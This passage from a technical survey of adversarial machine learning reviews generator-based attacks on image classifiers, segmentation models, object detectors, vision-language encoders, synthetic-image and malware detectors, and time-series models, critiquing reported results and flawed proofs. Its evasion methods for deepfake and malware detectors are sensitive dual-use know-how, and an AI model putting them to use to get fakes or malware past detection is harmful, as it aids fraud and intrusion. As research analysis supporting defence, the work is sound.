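A majority vote would usually count the second image as a success, although 40% of people agree with the classifier. It would also accept the third image about a third of the time. Requiring unanimity rejects nearly all of these ambiguous images, but also 23% of images that almost everyone reads as a 3. The 99.6% agreement on real digits gives little information about such cases, because most MNIST digits are easy to read.

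*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Brown, Carlini and colleagues, proposes a contest that uses the stricter rule. The task is to tell birds from bicycles, which people can do reliably on almost any image. Human labellers can also mark an image as ambiguous, and the dataset excludes every image on which they disagree.

Measuring the success rate for generated images requires both the classifier's answers and a human check, with a stated rule for combining people's votes. If a classifier assigns 98% of a generator's images to a class other than the one requested, and people confirm the requested class for 85% of those images, the attack's success rate is about 83%.

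### Shifting a trained generator

*AT-GAN* replaces the search for each image with training. Its first stage trains an ordinary generator $G_0$ that draws realistic images of a requested class. The second stage makes a copy, $G$, and trains it against the victim while $G_0$ stays frozen. The loss is

$$\alpha\,H\big(f(G(z,y)),y_t\big)+\beta\,\big\|G_0(z,y)+\rho-G(z,y)\big\|_2,$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy for a wrong label $y_t$ and $\rho$ is a small amount of random noise. The first term changes the victim's answer, and the second keeps the new image close to the one $G_0$ would draw from the same code. After training, $G$ turns any code and class into an image in one pass, without using the victim. This makes it hundreds of times faster than Song and colleagues' search.

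AT-GAN closely resembles an ATN. $G_0$ turns each code into an "original", and $\beta$ sets a soft penalty for departing from it. Unlike an ATN, AT-GAN also generates the originals, so the attacker never runs out of them.

*AT-GAN* calls its images "non-constrained" and presents them as a broader class than unrestricted adversarial examples, which it defines as images whose codes lie near a starting code. Song and colleagues apply that restriction in their search, but not in their definition of unrestricted adversarial examples, which already covers any image from AT-GAN that is realistic and fools the victim.

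The table shows white-box success rates averaged over four classifiers for MNIST, four for Fashion-MNIST and three for CelebA. Each cell gives the rate on undefended classifiers, then the rate on PGD-trained ones.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PGD | 97.9% / 33.2% | 95.3% / 31.0% | 95.1% / 10.9% |
| Latent search | 75.2% / 74.4% | 84.2% / 82.5% | 96.2% / 87.3% |
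| AT-GAN | 99.4% / 94.2% | 98.1% / 92.5% | 97.7% / 98.6% |

PGD training gave almost no protection against AT-GAN. But the attack success rates appear to use the requested class as the true label, so they may count cases where the generator was asked for a 3 and produced an image that people would read as a 5. The evidence that the images are realistic is mainly printed examples, some marked as unrealistic, and a plot in which the classes form separate clusters, as they do for real images.

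*AT-GAN* also presents a theorem that the KL divergence between the two generators' distributions approaches zero if every image from $G$ is close enough to the matching image from $G_0$. This doesn't follow. If $G_0$ always outputs a pixel value of 0 and $G$ always outputs 0.001, the images are almost identical, but the KL divergence is infinite because each distribution assigns zero probability to the other's output. The error in the proof is treating a small difference between images as a small difference between probability densities.

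### Attacks with diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and at each step a denoising network predicts the remaining noise and removes some of it. Generating even an ordinary image in 50 steps takes 50 passes through the network, so attacks that run the whole process are not one-pass attacks.

AdvDiff adds the victim classifier's gradient to the sampling steps, which pushes the image toward a wrong label as it forms. It can also adjust the starting noise and sample again. Running $R$ rounds of $S$ steps takes $RS$ denoising passes, plus the passes needed for the classifier's gradients.

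DiffAttack and Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack start from a photograph. They run the diffusion process backwards to find a latent code that reproduces it, alter the code with gradient steps against a surrogate, and denoise the result. DiffAttack is designed to preserve the photograph's structure, while the content-based attack allows larger changes in colour, texture and shape. Going back $T$ steps and updating the code $K$ times takes roughly $T+KT$ denoising passes, or 310 if $T=10$ and $K=30$. Backpropagating through the denoising steps adds as many as $KT$ backward passes, though an attack can avoid most of these by approximating the gradient.

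*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA; Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) skips the denoising and uses only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The encoder compresses a photograph into a code, 150 gradient steps change the code to raise a surrogate's loss, and the decoder turns the changed code into the adversarial image. Each step averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies, so one image takes 600 forward and backward passes through the surrogate and 150 through the decoder.

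The table compares LTA with DiffAttack and two iterative pixel attacks, GI-FGSM and P2FA. The success rates are averages over eight unseen classifiers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The third column gives the share of images that eight people in a separate user study judged to be original rather than modified.

| Images | Success rate | Judged original | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Seconds per image |
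|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | – | 91.5% | – | – | – | – |
| GI-FGSM | 46.2% | 19.2% | 25.9 | 0.323 | 95.8 | 0.5 |
| P2FA | 81.3% | 11.5% | 26.9 | 0.232 | 121.1 | 22.7 |
| DiffAttack | 45.9% | 57.0% | 23.3 | 0.124 | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| LTA | 88.7% | 19.0% | 22.3 | 0.235 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

PSNR measures how closely the pixels match the original, and higher is better. Lower is better for LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network computes from the two images, and for FID, which compares the features of a whole set of images with those of a reference set.

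LTA transferred best, but it probably made larger changes than the pixel attacks. Its nominal $L_\infty$ budget is 16 brightness steps. Changing every pixel by 16 steps gives a PSNR of 24.0, the lowest possible within that budget. LTA's average is 22.3, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps per pixel, compared with about 11 for P2FA. So some of LTA's images must exceed the budget, and probably most do.

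This is possible because LTA only penalises changes beyond the budget. Varying the nominal budget from 4 to 32 steps left its average success rate between 89.5% and 89.9%, which suggests that the penalty does little. LTA also averaged 70.8% against five defences, compared with 47.9% for the best rival, but larger changes may explain some of that lead too.

### Human judgements and automatic scores

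The user study supports the claim that generated images look more natural for DiffAttack but not for LTA. People judged LTA's images original about as often as those from GI-FGSM, which doesn't use a generative model. People still thought DiffAttack's images were modified 43% of the time, compared with 8.5% for unaltered photographs. The study used only 50 images per method, but the gap between DiffAttack and the other attacks is large.

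Song and colleagues' human test also had mixed results. They enlarged PGD's perturbations until its success rates on the two certified classifiers were close to those of their latent search. They paired each adversarial image with a real one and asked workers to identify the altered or generated image. Workers were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time with PGD, and 76.8% and 78.2% of the time with the latent search. The generated digits looked more natural than heavily perturbed ones, but people could still usually spot them. The result for AdvGAN's images was much closer to the 50% expected from guessing, but their perturbation budget was very small.

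Automatic scores don't always match human judgement. PSNR ranks DiffAttack below both pixel attacks, although people found its images far more natural. This can happen because a smooth change in colour can alter many pixels without looking wrong. LPIPS correctly ranks DiffAttack first but puts P2FA second, although people found P2FA the least convincing. FID ranks all four attacks in the same order as people did, but four attacks are too few to show that it generally predicts human judgement.

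### Fooling detectors of synthetic images

A synthetic-image detector classifies images as real or generated. The correct label depends on how an image was made, so a generated face remains synthetic even if everyone thinks it is a photograph. This makes the labels unambiguous, but an attack can still degrade the image.

Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) studied a one-pass attack called Tricker in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*. Like an autoencoding ATN, Tricker takes a synthetic image and outputs a whole new version. They trained it against a frozen detector, with one loss for the detector's classification and another for the change to the image. They tested it on four detectors with images from five generators and measured recall, the share of synthetic images that a detector catches.

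Tricker reduced average recall from 90.4% to 0.7% on the detectors it had trained against, about the same as two iterative attacks, MIG (1.6%) and MuMoDIG (0.4%). It took 13 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.4 to 16 seconds for the iterative attacks. Counting training time, Tricker became faster overall after 608 to 7,956 images, depending on the detector and the iterative attack.

Tricker transferred less well than the iterative attacks, unlike many generators tested on ImageNet classifiers. Detectors it hadn't trained against had a recall of 68.0% on its images, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. Versions trained against the detector RINE reduced the recall of another detector, GramNet, to 6%, but versions trained against GramNet left RINE's recall at 96%.

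JPEG compression also weakened Tricker. On the detectors Tricker had trained against, compression raised recall from 0.7% to 32.2%, whereas MIG kept recall at 0.5%. On other detectors, recall fell from 68.0% to 54.8% when Tricker's images were compressed, but compression without any attack already lowers recall to 55.1%, so Tricker added almost nothing. Awad and colleagues instead interpret the drop as evidence that compression helps Tricker transfer.

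Tricker had the best average LPIPS, at 0.04, compared with 0.19 for MIG and 0.15 for MuMoDIG. The ranking depends on the detector, though. Against GramNet, the iterative attacks typically changed pixels by less than 2 brightness steps and Tricker by more than 6. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can't fully replace a study with people.

*TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026) makes a face image adversarial while a diffusion model is generating it. It leaves the model unchanged and steers the sampling with gradients from three surrogate detectors and confidence scores from the target detector. Each face takes 50 denoising steps and about 1,000 queries, so TIGA is a search even though it needs no original image.

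TIGA fooled all four target detectors on 100% of the images they had previously caught. R²BA, the strongest rival in image quality, applies common edits such as blur and compression to a finished image, and averaged 99.6%. The two attacks differed more in how well they transferred to five detectors that neither had used. The table gives the share of synthetic faces that each of these detectors labelled real.

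| Unseen detector | No attack | R²BA, DeiT target | TIGA, DeiT target | TIGA, EfficientNet target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN | 77.9% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| DIRE | 90.6% | 95.7% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Uni | 21.3% | 20.9% | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| Effort | 22.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% | 67.0% |
| PGC | 4.3% | 9.3% | 49.1% | 22.2% |

The first two detectors missed most of the faces even without an attack, so their results show little. On the other three, TIGA transferred much better than R²BA, though its success depended heavily on the target detector and the surrogates. TIGA also has more freedom because it can produce a different face, while R²BA has to edit a finished one. Du and colleagues note that TIGA can change hair colour or skin tone.

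Du and colleagues measure image quality with BRISQUE, which estimates visible distortion without comparing the image to an original. TIGA scored 20.2 and R²BA scored 24.9 (lower is better). But BRISQUE doesn't measure whether the face matches the requested description or would convince a person, and none of their four measures involves human judges.

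## Generators for other tasks and kinds of data

The training loop for an attack generator works on almost any victim model that can pass gradients back to its input. The loss has to change for segmentation models and object detectors, because they don't output a single label. Some kinds of data also restrict what the generator may output.

### A label for every pixel

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. To attack one, GAP keeps its generator and computes the cross-entropy over all $n$ pixels. The untargeted loss becomes

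$$-\log\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the victim gives the true label at pixel $k$. In a targeted attack, the target is a whole map of labels.

The outer logarithm has less effect here than in classification, where it shifts training toward images the victim still classifies correctly. Within one image, it divides every pixel's gradient by the same number, so a pixel whose true label has already dropped to 1% probability still gets ten times the weight of one at 90%.

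Poursaeed and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation model, on street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. Targeted success is the share of pixels to which the model assigns the label in the target map. Mean IoU measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Measure | $\epsilon=5$ | $\epsilon=10$ | $\epsilon=20$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
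| Iterative universal, targeted | Success | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| GAP universal, targeted | Success | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| GAP image-fed, targeted | Success | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |
| GAP universal, untargeted | Mean IoU | 12.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| GAP image-fed, untargeted | Mean IoU | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

At $\epsilon=10$, adapting the perturbation to each image raised targeted success by only 4 points, compared with 37 in GAP's attacks on Inception v3. The target map was the same for every photograph, and the universal perturbation came to resemble it, so a fixed pattern could achieve most of the success. The success rates also include pixels that would have matched the map without an attack, and Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how many there were.

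An attack that ruins the whole segmentation map is easy to notice. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (Chen, Wang and Crandall, 2021) trains a generator to change the labels of people and leave all other labels unchanged. To remove a person from the map, it replaces the label of each person pixel with the victim model's second most likely class, which is often the wall or pavement behind. The generator is trained with a cross-entropy loss against this edited map. A second branch of the network learns to segment the original image, on the theory that both tasks need the same spatial features.

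With a budget of 10, the attack relabelled 67% to 75% of the targeted pixels on three street datasets and preserved the labels of 91% to 97% of the others. Moving people to a new position was harder, with 56% to 68% relabelled and 85% to 91% preserved.

Chen and colleagues also report success rates of 93% to 97% when the generator and the victim model were trained on different datasets. These figures are hard to interpret. The rate for Cityscapes is 96.3%, higher than both the 74.7% relabelled and the 91.4% preserved in the main test, so it can't be an average of the two. If the rate covers all pixels and people fill 2% of a picture, an attack with no effect would score 98%.

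### Boxes around objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class. Proposal-based detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, pick out regions that may contain objects and then classify them. Regression-based detectors, such as SSD, predict boxes and classes directly. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), designed to fool both kinds.

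UEA takes its generator and discriminator from AdvGAN, adds an $L_2$ penalty on changes to the image, and trains against Faster R-CNN with two further losses. The class loss covers every region $t_n$ that the detector proposes with a score of at least 0.7:

$$L_{\text{class}}=\sum_n\big[s_{l_n}(t_n)-s_{\hat l_n}(t_n)\big],$$

where $s$ is a raw class score, $l_n$ is the true class and $\hat l_n$ is a wrong class chosen at random. SSD proposes no regions, so Wei and colleagues added a loss on the features that the detector computes first:

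$$L_{\text{feat}}=\sum_m\big\|A_m\circ(X_m-R_m)\big\|_2.$$

Here $X_m$ is the adversarial image's feature map at layer $m$, and $R_m$ is a random map that stays fixed during training. The weights $A_m$ are largest where many confident proposals overlap, and $\circ$ denotes position-by-position multiplication. LTP pushes features away from their original values in any direction, whereas UEA pulls object features toward $R_m$.

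The table compares UEA with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an iterative attack that uses the same class loss and often needs 150 to 200 steps. It reports detection accuracy as mean average precision (mAP, from 0 to 1) on 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Measure | Clean images | DAG | UEA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mAP of Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| mAP of SSD300 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
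| Seconds per image | – | 9.3 | 0.01 |

UEA matched DAG on the detector it was trained against and was about 930 times faster, not counting training. Its success on SSD comes largely from the feature loss, since a version with only the class loss did limited damage to SSD. However, both detectors compute their features with VGG-16. Wei and colleagues expect UEA to work on most detectors, but they didn't test one with a different feature network.

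They also attacked video by altering every frame, which cut accuracy from 0.43 to 0.03 on Faster R-CNN and from 0.50 to 0.06 on SSD300. The paper gives inconsistent speeds, with 100 frames per second in the text but 0.3 seconds, apparently per frame, in the video results. A live attack on video at 25 to 30 frames per second allows at most 40 milliseconds per frame, so only the faster speed would be sufficient.

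### Matching an embedding

A vision-language model takes pictures and text, and often has no fixed list of classes to attack. Its image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. AnyAttack (2025) uses the embedding of a chosen picture as the target. Its generator takes this embedding and outputs a perturbation that gives an unrelated picture a similar embedding when added to it.

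Every training picture can supply its own target, so the attacker needs no labels. GAKer also matches features of a target picture, but it trains on a selected set of classes. The approach assumes that the victim's encoder represents pictures much as the surrogate's does. Success against commercial models available in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about models released in 2026, which may use different encoders.

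### Features that can only be added

Malware detectors often receive a list of ones and zeros that records, for example, which system functions a program calls. Deleting a call could break the program, so Hu and Tan's MalGAN (2017) only lets its generator add features. If $m$ is the program's feature vector and $o$ is the generator's output, the new vector is

$$m'=\max(m,o),$$

taken entry by entry. With $m=(1,0,0,1)$ and $o=(0.2,0.9,0.3,0.1)$, this gives $(1,0.9,0.3,1)$. Training uses these fractional values so that gradients can flow, and the finished attack rounds them to $(1,1,0,1)$.

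Many malware detectors, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. MalGAN therefore trains a neural network to imitate the detector's outputs and trains the generator against this substitute. AdvGAN later used distillation in a similar way. Hu and Tan reported detection rates close to zero for MalGAN's examples, including when the detector was a random forest.

These rates are for feature vectors, and a vector need not correspond to a working program. An attacker might add a harmless call to an unused part of the code, but that could change other features, such as file size or the order of calls. A detector that uses those features might then catch the real file. A realistic test would require building each program, checking that it still works, and running the detector on it. Images avoid most of this problem because any array of valid pixel values is an image.

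### Time series

*GENADA* attacks classifiers of time series, such as records of household power use. All its datasets have two classes, so the generator can minimise the cross-entropy for the wrong class. The table gives fooling rates averaged over three victim models: a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer.

| Dataset | FGSM | I-FGSM, 10 steps | GENADA, one pass | GENADA, iterative |
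|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PowerCons | 37.5% | 55.8% | 43.4% | 66.3% |
| GunPoint | 49.1% | 92.6% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Strawberry | 56.0% | 91.2% | 90.4% | 72.9% |

The one-pass version did better in five of the nine combinations of dataset and victim, but the iterative version had a slightly higher average success rate, 73.7% against 70.8%. Individual results varied widely. On PowerCons, the iterative version fooled the recurrent network on 67.4% of series, while the one-pass version fooled it on 18.5%. On Strawberry, the one-pass version fooled the convolutional network on 97.3% of series, while the iterative version fooled it on 53.0%. The two versions are the same attack when the iterative one takes a single step, so the iterative version shouldn't do worse if the attacker can choose the number of steps. Its failures probably come from training.

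The comparison with FGSM and I-FGSM favours GENADA, because each of its rates is the best among several generator architectures.

*GENADA* reports that both versions generate attacks faster than the gradient methods. If the generator is as large as the victim model, the iterative version's 15 passes should take about half as long as ten-step I-FGSM but five times as long as FGSM, so it would need a much smaller generator to be faster than FGSM.

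Another version is trained to reproduce stored I-FGSM perturbations, using a squared-error loss. On Strawberry, which has 613 training series, the best of these generators nearly matched I-FGSM. On GunPoint, which has 50, weaker generators did much worse.

*GENADA* also includes a theorem that bounds the amortisation gap, which is the loss given up by using the generator's output instead of the best perturbation. If the output is always within a distance $\eta$ of the best perturbation, the theorem bounds the gap by $L\eta^2/2$, where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change. This bound fails when the loss equals the perturbation $\delta$, a single number with a budget of 0.2. A generator that outputs 0.15 falls short by 0.05, but $L=0$ for a linear loss, so the bound is zero. The proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction. The correct bound also includes $\eta$ times the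 size of the gradient at the best perturbation.

### Protecting photographs from deepfakes

Perturbations can help synthetic images fool detectors and pass as real, but they can also prevent fakes. Someone who perturbs a photograph before publishing it may stop a deepfake model from editing the face or swapping it into another picture. If $F$ is the deepfake model and $x$ is the photograph, they look for a small $\delta$ that makes $F(x+\delta)$ as different as possible from $F(x)$.

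Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared seven protection methods on eight deepfake models. Only SCOL and NullSwap are learned generators. Each trains a network to rebuild a photograph while changing the identity it conveys, and neither needs access to the deepfake model it is used against. The other five (PGD, Disrupting, DF-RAP, Anti-Forgery and Latent Attack) optimise a perturbation for each photograph.

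To measure the effect on identity, Baek and colleagues use a face-recognition model to compute the distance $d$ between the original photograph and the fake:

$$\text{CIDR}=1-\frac{d_{\text{unprotected}}}{d_{\text{protected}}}.$$

If protection raises the distance from 0.4 to 0.8, CIDR is 0.5. The table compares the learned methods with PGD run against the deepfake model itself and with CMUA, which optimises one perturbation against several models. In this comparison, CMUA optimised its perturbation against two other models, DiffAE and SimSwap.

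| Deepfake model | PGD, full access | CMUA, transferred | SCOL | NullSwap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StarGAN | 0.376 | 0.112 | 0.239 | 0.279 |
| StyleCLIP | 0.534 | 0.080 | 0.394 | 0.568 |
| pSp-mix | 0.194 | 0.017 | 0.168 | 0.286 |
| BlendFace | 0.385 | 0.007 | 0.229 | 0.398 |

Optimised perturbations hardly transferred. CMUA did slightly better than PGD aimed at either DiffAE or SimSwap alone, but it had almost no effect on BlendFace. Its exact figures are doubtful because seven of its eight results on these four models are identical to those of another method, LEAT, which suggests a copying error.

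Both learned methods did far better than CMUA, and NullSwap beat PGD with full access on three of the four models. NullSwap may have done so well partly because it is trained to change facial identity, which is what CIDR measures. It barely changes how the fake looks, so a person might still recognise the face. On StarGAN, the mean squared difference between the fakes with and without protection was 0.005, compared with 1.37 for PGD.

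The learned methods also alter the photograph more. The typical change per pixel, calculated from PSNR, is about 30 brightness steps for SCOL and 8 for NullSwap, compared with 4 to 5 for PGD. SCOL could degrade the image more than many people would accept.

Baek and colleagues also give the optimised methods a transfer score, which divides the effect of a perturbation made for another deepfake model by the effect of one made for the model under test. PGD's average for SimSwap is 0.47. This overstates transfer, because the score includes BRISQUE, which isn't zero even when protection does nothing.

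Ordinary image processing can remove the protection too. When Baek and colleagues compressed photographs protected with PGD as JPEGs at quality 70, the protection's effect on StarGAN's output fell from 1.37 to 0.002.
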